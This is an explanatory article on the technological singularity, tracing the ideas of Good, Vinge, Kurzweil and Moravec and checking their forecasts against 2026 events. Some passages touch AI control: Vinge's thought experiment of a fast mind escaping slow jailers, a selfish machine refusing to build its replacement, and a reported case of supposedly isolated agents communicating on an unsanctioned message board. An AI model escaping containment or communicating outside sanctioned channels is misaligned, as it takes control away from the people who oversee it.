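# The Technological Singularity: The Proposed Stages from Human to Machine Intelligence and How Plausible Each Is

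## What the singularity means and which stages it is said to have

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point after which intelligence greater than human drives technological change and older ways of forecasting fail. That intelligence could be a computer program, a human brain working closely with machines, or a brain improved through biology. Writers disagree about whether the singularity can happen, what would trigger it, how fast it would proceed, and whether anyone can say anything useful about life afterward.

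Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function has no finite value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. Outside mathematics, the word's meanings range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, according to the community encyclopedia of LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion. These meanings differ widely, since rapid change has come several times since the steam engine, and a person could expect much more of it while thinking a superhuman machine impossible.

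### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he helped to found. For each school, he described a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology help produce further advances, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Kurzweil calls this acceleration the law of accelerating returns. The school's strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, which would let forecasters date future inventions fairly precisely.

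The event horizon school, which originates with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on them will make the future different in kind. The strong version holds that nobody can know what a smarter mind would do without being that smart, so the future past that point is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded".

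The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence creates technology, and if technology can create better intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop then runs away. Yudkowsky compares it to nuclear fission, because each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, before the chain dies out. If it is 1.1, each round is 10% larger than the last until the chain reaches a physical limit. More recently, Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* separates a runaway in software alone from one that also needs better chip designs, and from one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well.

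Yudkowsky objected that the strong claims contradict each other, although the core claims support each other. For example, a forecast for 2099 might assume that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, continues unchanged after smarter-than-human AI arrives. Nobody can make that forecast if the horizon claim is right. If the explosion claim is right, the forecast is too slow, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a schedule set by human engineers. The explosion and horizon claims also conflict, since anyone who expects a runaway to end in superintelligence is already predicting a good deal about what lies beyond the horizon.

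Kurzweil and Vinge both describe what comes after the Singularity, although each suggests that it can't be predicted. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, Kurzweil (2005) likens the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon and expects it before the middle of this century. Yet he also forecasts that by the century's end, about fifty years past that horizon, the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Vinge predicts less, but after discarding existing models he still describes minds that communicate at enormous bandwidth and can copy and merge pieces of themselves.

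The strong horizon claim is probably too strong, because details become unpredictable well before outcomes do. A spectator who could not predict the next move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could still have predicted losing to it. How much remains predictable depends on the size of the gap between the minds. In an email debate collected as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the programmer Hal Finney set out the analogy that makes prediction look hopeless, in which a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. The analogy assumes a very large gap, which the core claim does not imply.

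### The stages, and who needs them

Six stages come out of the standard accounts when one combines them:

1. Dependence on machines: people hand over so much work and judgment that they could no longer manage without the machines.
2. Augmented minds: tools, networks, implants or biology raise human ability above its natural level.
3. Human-level machines: a machine does intellectual work of every kind about as well as a person.
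4. Runaway self-improvement: machines design better machines, which design better ones again, up to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.
5. Uploading: someone copies a particular person's mind into a computer, where it goes on thinking.
6. A transformed economy: machines do most of the work and output grows far faster than it ever has.

None of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil has all six stages in that order. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) has the shortest version. In it, a machine that is good enough at design starts designing a better machine, the explosion follows, machines take over the problems of science and technology, and people no longer need to work. This version includes the third, fourth and sixth stages but omits implants and copied minds. On one reading, even the third stage is optional, since the first machine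 only needs to be good at designing machines.

Vinge treats augmented minds and human-level machines as alternatives. He lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Any one of these would be enough, and he suspects that building on existing humans is much easier than building a mind from nothing. He does not list uploading. He treats the replacement of people in higher and higher-level jobs as a symptom that the Singularity is near, not a cause of it. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected a glut of technical riches but no Singularity.

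Kurzweil puts the stages in a different order. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that machines will first match human intelligence and then far exceed it. Only after that will robots too small to see enter people's bodies and brains, intimately merging humans with machines. Most augmentation therefore comes after human-level machines. It is also the goal, since Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the culmination of the merger between biological thinking and technology, after which human and machine are no longer distinct. Merger is a broader idea than uploading, because it includes adding tiny robots to a brain that stays in its skull and is not copied. Kurzweil also has less need of a separate intelligence explosion, because in his account the acceleration began billions of years ago with the evolution of life.

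Evidence against a stage therefore weakens some of these arguments more than others. Proof that uploading is impossible would not affect Good's or Vinge's argument. Proof that machines cannot improve on their own design would refute Good's argument and seriously weaken Vinge's, but Kurzweil could still cite his curves.

### Growth that never reaches infinity, and growth that does

"Exponential" has an exact meaning, though people often use it to mean "fast". Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, reaches infinity in a finite time.

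A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and k is the constant percentage growth rate. The doubling time is also constant, about 69 years at 1 percent a year. The quantity grows without limit over time, but it is finite on every date.

In the simplest hyperbolic case the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the size:

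dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

The percentage growth rate is now kx, so it rises with x, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If x starts at 1 and initially grows at 1 percent a year, the doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many of them fit within 100 years.

| Year | Exponential (k = 0.01) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.01) | Hyperbolic growth rate per year |
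|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.72 | no finite value | none |
| 101 | 2.75 | −100 | none |

After twenty years the two curves differ by about 2 percent, a gap too small to detect in most historical data. After a hundred years, one has not quite tripled, while the other has risen to infinity and then turned negative.

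Kurzweil's curves are exponential, and he concedes that in strict mathematics the growth rates "will still be finite". He writes of a "knee" where the trend becomes noticeable, but the knee moves whenever one redraws the graph on a different scale. A date for the Singularity therefore has to come from something besides the curve, such as an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Growth in Good's loop might be hyperbolic, since the intelligence that grows also produces the growth, but that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one harder.

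### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

One well-known hyperbolic formula has a date attached, which has just passed. In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle because they compete. But humans communicate and can join forces against nature, the three reasoned, so more people might mean better living conditions and faster growth. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the model as dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k) with k about 1, which is nearly the squared case above.

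The three fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical miss was about 7 percent, over two thousand years. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining, so the one that began in 1960 should have taken 34 years. (The article prints the fraction as 0.445, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 0.503.) At t = 2026.87, in mid-November 2026, the denominator is zero. The choice of the 13th was a joke, as the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*: it was von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way.

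The table compares the formula's values with the actual population, in billions. The 1960 population is the rough figure Gibbs gives, those for 1987 to 2022 come from Population Review's *World Population* (2026), and the July 2026 figure is the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
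| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula forecast population well, and if anything its forecasts were too low. In 1987 Umpleby, who has kept a record of the dispute, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the population began to fall behind the forecast in about 1993.

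The growth rate diverged from the formula much earlier than the total population did. The formula requires growth of 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2 percent in 1977, 3 percent in 1994 and 14 percent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at just over 2 percent in 1963 and had dropped below 1 percent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The supposed mechanism, in which more people produce faster growth, therefore stopped working about thirty years before the totals showed it. The totals still fit the theory well in 1990 because the population had started ahead of the curve and for a while grew faster than the curve required, a lead that took decades to use up.

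This happened because people chose to have fewer children, and Cohen faults von Foerster for not allowing for it. His criticism is fair to the equation but a little unfair to the article, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", or population thermostat, and calculates that it would have to roughly halve the birth rate. MacEachern notes that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster was writing tongue in cheek and expected some such limit to take effect. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects that the world's population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092 and then decline.

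A formula fails at the point where it gives an infinite value. A reader in 1960 could properly conclude that a pattern two thousand years old would have to break before 2027 or so, but could not tell from the formula what would break it or that growth would peak within three years. The same goes for any model in which technology or output becomes infinite on some date.

The feedback loop behind the formula may still have been real. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the episode as a cancelled singularity in which more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people, until slower population growth broke the link. He suggests that AI might restore it by letting money buy AI systems that do research. If he is right, hyperbolic growth could resume, but again only until something outside the equation stopped it.

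### What to ask of every stage

Each of the six stages can be judged by four questions: is it possible, what would cause it, what has anyone measured, and does it depend on the stage before? The population formula fit the measurements very well, but it failed because the cause behind it stopped operating.

The odds depend heavily on whether each stage needs the one before it or the stages are separate routes to the same result. If each of four stages has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of completing all four is 41 percent. If two independent routes each have a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. Good's argument is a sequence in which each stage needs the one before. Vinge describes alternative routes and gives their number as a reason for confidence. But he also says that three of his four routes depend largely on better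 computer hardware, so a stall in hardware could block all three.

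## 1958 to 1993: from von Neumann's remark to Vinge's forecast

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

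That one sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam does not date the conversation, quote von Neumann directly or say which of them used the word "singularity". He may have meant "essential singularity" in the mathematical sense, a point near which a function takes nearly every possible value infinitely often rather than simply growing toward infinity. Or he may only have meant an important turning point.

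Either way, the remark concerns accelerating change, not superhuman minds. Von Neumann's published worries were similar. In *Can We Survive Technology* (1955), he blamed a growing global crisis on the environment in which technology has to develop. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from John von Neumann’s*, he argued that technology was in conflict with the world's geographical and political units. He thought that banning one obnoxious invention would not help, because the parts of technology are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would be enough.

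### Good's argument

Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, did write about machines overtaking people. In a 1951 passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in a timeline of such ideas, Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, proposed a specific mechanism: a machine that designs machines. Good described it in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which became his 1959 report. The phrase "intelligence explosion" came later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. Together the two texts argue as follows:

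1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defines as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines can design better ones in turn.
5. An intelligence explosion follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

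The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever need to make. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument in a stricter form. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) defined "explosive" fairly modestly, as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

The second premise is that design is one skill among others. This is true by definition for the machine of 1965, since the definition covers every intellectual activity. But so broad a definition makes the first premise harder to satisfy, because a real machine might be superb at mathematics and poor at engineering. The 1959 version requires only a machine that is "good enough" at design.

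"Any man" is also a single person, whereas large teams build computers, so a machine that beats the best engineer might still achieve less than the company that made it. Good partly answers this in his 1962 essay by pointing out that machines could communicate far faster than a human committee, which depends on speech, and so could act as a single machine.

The fourth premise is too weak to support Good's conclusion, because improvement at every generation is not enough for an explosion. If the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better at design, and every later generation achieves the same gain, then after fifty generations the newest machine is 117 times as good as the first. If each gain is instead half the one before (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), every machine is still better than its designer, as the premise requires, but none is ever more than about 21 percent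 better than the first. Good does not show that the gains would stay large enough for an explosion.

Good argued from cost. In 1962 he wrote that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's for many times the price, and one with a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. He used similar reasoning against B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that, if someone could build one, doubling the cost would give ultraintelligence.

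This makes it plausible that the range from an average person to a genius is narrow in engineering terms. It is much weaker evidence about the range above Newton, for which there are no examples. Good recognized this problem and wondered in a footnote whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organize, as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none exists. If there were one, the best hope of an explosion would be to breed human geniuses who might work out how to raise it.

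The argument's last unstated assumption is that only design limits the work. A new machine also requires money, factories, experiments and a willing designer. Good recognized that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, as one did in a science fiction story he had read, but he suggested that its owners could let it improve itself by adding equipment. He also worried about money, estimating that simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He said little about experiments, but the editor of the 1962 volume added a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

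### Docility, survival and dates

Good made his claim about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is circular as a safety plan, since a machine must already be fairly docile before anyone can trust its advice on keeping it docile. In his 1958 lecture he had said more bluntly that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. By 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

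Good's 1965 paper opens with a sentence declaring that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In an extract on Gizmodo, James Barrat complains that writers who quote the paragraph on the explosion usually leave this sentence out. Good never defends it at length. He expected the machines to solve problems that "microbes and men" had created and to give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Half joking, he valued one machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world. But he was unsure whether the value was positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. According to a Roanoke College page on Good, which draws on Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he later thought that "survival" should read "extinction".

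His dates were much too early. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. He made these forecasts by comparing the number of neurons in the brain with the speed of electronic parts, which he expected to be about a million times faster than neurons.

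His predictions about design were much more accurate. In the 1965 paper, he predicted a very large artificial neural network that would work in parallel, learn partly by reinforcement, handle ordinary language well, and use a conventional computer and an information-retrieval system. Apart from his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, this describes a leading AI system in 2026 fairly well.

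Good also argued that the transition would be sudden. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so only a very short time would separate having no good machines from having a great many superb ones. Instead, AI became useful to hundreds of millions of people without setting off an intelligence explosion. Good himself wanted a slower transition, and he recommended work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would give people more time to adapt.

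### Vinge's version

Vinge used von Neumann's word, "singularity," for the event Good had described. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he identifies a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt to do this in print. The extract under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and complained that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible to write. He got around this problem in three stories from 1984 to 1986 in which, as the Long Now Foundation describes them, a few people cut off from time return to find that the rest of humanity has vanished and nobody knows why.

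Vinge made the full case ten years later, in a paper he gave at a NASA symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, the version he revised for a magazine, Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. He credited Good with the essence of the runaway but said Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a little unfair to Good, who had written about extermination in 1959, though the passage Vinge quoted does not mention it.

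Vinge argued for sudden change by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, by trying things out in the world and dying when they fail. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run those mental simulations much faster still would outpace people as people outpace animals. The analogy makes a jump in the pace of progress believable, but it gives no estimate of the jump's size.

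Of his four routes, Vinge argued most briefly for computers that become superhumanly intelligent. If anyone can build a machine equal to a human, he wrote, there is "little doubt" that a better one will follow soon. For networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, he pointed to the Internet. He thought people vastly underestimated its influence, and took its anarchic growth as a sign of its potential.

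Vinge gave the most practical detail on intelligence amplification, his term for closely linking people and computers. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for mixed teams of humans and computers, and tools that would make a group more effective than its individual members. He wrote that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million, but only if surgeons could place a web of electrodes with "exquisite precision". To get around this, he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow with the connection in place. Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove the safer route, but he ended up unsure because it could create a "rather sinister elite" of people who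 still had the competitive instincts of their evolutionary past.

Vinge wrote least about biological improvement of the brain, the only route that did not seem to need better computers. In 2003 he added that this route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

Vinge's date therefore rested on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly Vinge's range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power.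 Another thought single neurons might do so much computing that computers fell short by a factor of ten billion.

These figures fit badly with Vinge's expectations about software. He thought it would be difficult to write, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and the software would take longer still, he had little reason to be surprised by an event after 2030.

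### A faster mind and a better one

Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is qualitatively better, whatever its speed.

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge thought speed alone would make a mind hard to contain. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. He thought that over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a way to escape. He also doubted that built-in rules could make a machine safe, since rules strict enough to work would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favor the dangerous models.

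He illustrated the limits of speed by imagining a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take under nine hours, and the dog would presumably still be unable to do algebra. The example shows that speed cannot supply an ability that is missing altogether. It is less clear that humans lack any comparable ability, since a person can already learn algebra, write down a result and build on other people's work. A fast human mind might therefore get a very long way.

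A weakly superhuman designer could start Good's loop, because a good engineer's mind running a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of engineering in one year. Max More, a philosopher who wrote about human enhancement, objected in 1998 that a very fast human-level mind would still have to wait for its experiments, would need the cooperation of slower people, and would have no better ideas about intelligence than people do. He argued that humans can already get much of the benefit of faster thinking by dividing a problem among many researchers, and that they had not produced a superhuman mind that way.

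### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it deeply. In his view, each advance in automation gives such an economic, military or artistic advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This explains why no country or company would want to stop alone, but not why they couldn't stop together, especially if all of them were as frightened as Vinge supposes. An agreement would have to include every serious competitor and catch cheats, which is difficult but possible in principle. Vinge's reliance on hardware also weakens his claim, because if the event requires the most advanced chips, governments can watch the few factories able to make them. The claim is stronger if better software eventually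 makes ordinary computers sufficient.

Vinge thought people could influence the Singularity even if they could not prevent it. He wrote that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set the initial conditions and make events less hostile than they might otherwise be. But choosing good initial conditions requires some idea of what they lead to, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the future past the Singularity is unknowable.

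### The argument over an unknowable future

Vinge stated the claim in its strongest form in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University preserves in a collection of predictions. He said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, the economist Robin Hanson tried to have the idea properly examined in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He complained that conversations about it ranged too widely to test anything. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good was invited but did not reply.

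The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. The first two could be true even if the third is false. Bostrom added that if nobody could know anything about life after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought some knowledge was possible because the builders of a superintelligence could influence its values, and a very powerful agent will tend to make the world fit its values. He acknowledged that this reasoning holds only if the builders make no serious mistake. Knowing a superintelligence's goal would also not reveal the details, since a person might know that its goal is to maximize pleasure and still have no idea what arrangement of matter does that.

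Michael Nielsen, a physicist, asked what "unpredictable" means. Nobody could be certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but it was possible to give Clinton a very high probability of winning. Prediction in this sense only requires some futures to be more likely than others. Physics also rules out some futures, whatever the intelligence involved. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so even a superintelligence could not build such a device.

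Vinge had compared people facing a posthuman mind to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and well-developed sciences of the mind. Groups of people can also understand things that no single person does. He saw a view of the future that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than one blocked by a wall, and asked Vinge to disown the word "unknowable" because it stopped clever people from thinking further.

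In his reply, Vinge still intuitively favored the strong claim, but he conceded that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose top-level mind was not much deeper than a person's, with far richer processing underneath. At a minimum, he held that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. That position is sensible, and Hanson's side had the better arguments about the stronger one. But Hanson was disappointed with the weaker claim, and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

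Several replies addressed the speed of progress rather than prediction, and they apply to Good's argument too. Hanson noted that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law: "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder." Max More expected a "Surge, not a Singularity", because businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent.

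### Vinge's signs in December 2026

As one symptom of the approaching Singularity, Vinge expected automation to take over higher- and higher-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. Automation has since reached some very high-level work. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

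The unemployment has not followed. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put the American unemployment rate at 4.0 percent. AI may have affected hiring, though. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported research showing that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts, but the researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

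He also expected ideas to spread ever faster, so that even radical ones would soon seem commonplace. As evidence, he recalled that when he began writing in the mid-1960s, it was easy to find ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by the 1990s the delay seemed more like eighteen months. In the passage that Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge* (2002) reprints, he admits that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Aaronson described something similar in a blog post of November 25, 2026. He said that he had almost forgotten, within days, an AI-assisted result on quantum proofs that would have been one of the best of 2025. These impressions agree, but neither is a measurement, and Vinge did not say how to make one.

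The third symptom would come with the event itself, which Vinge thought would probably surprise even the researchers involved. They would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". No sudden awakening of this kind has happened so far, but there have been smaller surprises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. That surprise was about the agents' behavior rather than their capability. On capability, Google DeepMind reported a steady rise in its internal index, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026).

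Vinge also wrote that if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. The clock speeds of ordinary processors did stop climbing steeply in the middle of that decade, at three to four billion cycles per second, but this was because faster chips ran too hot. The automation of chip design went on advancing, and total computing power kept growing as manufacturers put more transistors on each chip and ran many calculations in parallel. The slowdown Vinge described has therefore not appeared. This removes one reason to expect no Singularity, but it does not prove that one will happen.

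In his 1998 reply to the commentators, Vinge suggested a better test, based on the possibility that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. A thousandfold improvement in machines would then bring only three times the benefit of a tenfold one, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. In the discussion that followed, he ranked this kind of failure as the second most likely future, after a very sudden Singularity. He looked for a change in how people made software. He would bet on failure if they kept specifying every step, but if they turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology, he thought the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms in ten or fifteen years.

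That would have been between 2008 and 2013, and he was close. Artificial neural networks, which developers train instead of programming step by step, took over image recognition from 2012, and all the leading AI systems now use them. This prediction is more impressive than any of the symptoms in the 1993 paper, because most software engineers in 1998 were moving in the opposite direction.

Good's deadline passed a quarter of a century ago, but Vinge's range has four years left. Whether Vinge is right depends partly on what counts as the event. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is superhuman work in one field. Vinge's standard was higher, since he called the intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity.

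## 1988 to 2005: Moravec's and Kurzweil's timetables

Vinge took his dates from the trend in computer hardware, but predicting a date from that trend also requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecast most people at the 1992 workshop accepted, based his estimate on the eye. Kurzweil combined a similar estimate with a much broader theory of why technology speeds up to produce the best-known timetable for the singularity.

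### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec began considering the question in the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe running a million instructions per second was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon program could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million microprocessors.

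He found a better method for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which also describes a way of moving a mind into a machine. The retina does some processing before it sends signals to the brain, and engineers had written programs that do roughly the same job for robots. This gave him an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. Each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
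2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The whole brain needs more than the retina in proportion to its size.

In the 1980s, Moravec compared the size of the brain and the retina by their number of neurons. This gave an estimate of ten trillion operations per second for the brain, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared them by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the estimate rose to 100 trillion. But the price of computing had also fallen faster than he expected, so he still predicted that computers would be powerful enough in the 2020s, now at about $1,000.

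The third step is by far the weakest. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by those counts would give one trillion instructions a second, a hundredth of the figure Moravec chose. He offered Deep Blue as a check on his estimate. Its special chips handled chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running three trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction.

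When growth is exponential, errors of this kind have a limited effect on the predicted date. A hundredfold error moves it by less than seven years if computing per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, and by nearly seventeen years if doubling takes two and a half years.

His figure also covers only hardware. It allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and nobody had written most of those programs. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines of this power to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after the hardware became cheap.

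### The law of accelerating returns

Moravec extended one curve. Kurzweil claimed that the curve is one case of a general law, which covers biological evolution as well as technology. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes three things that drive it:

- People use the best tools of one stage to build the tools of the next, so progress speeds up exponentially.
- As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money and researchers, so the growth rate itself rises.
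- Any one method eventually runs out of room for improvement, and then a different method takes over.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. Before the integrated circuit, engineers built calculating machines from electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He concluded that Moore's law described only the fifth method in a longer trend, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but the trend to continue.

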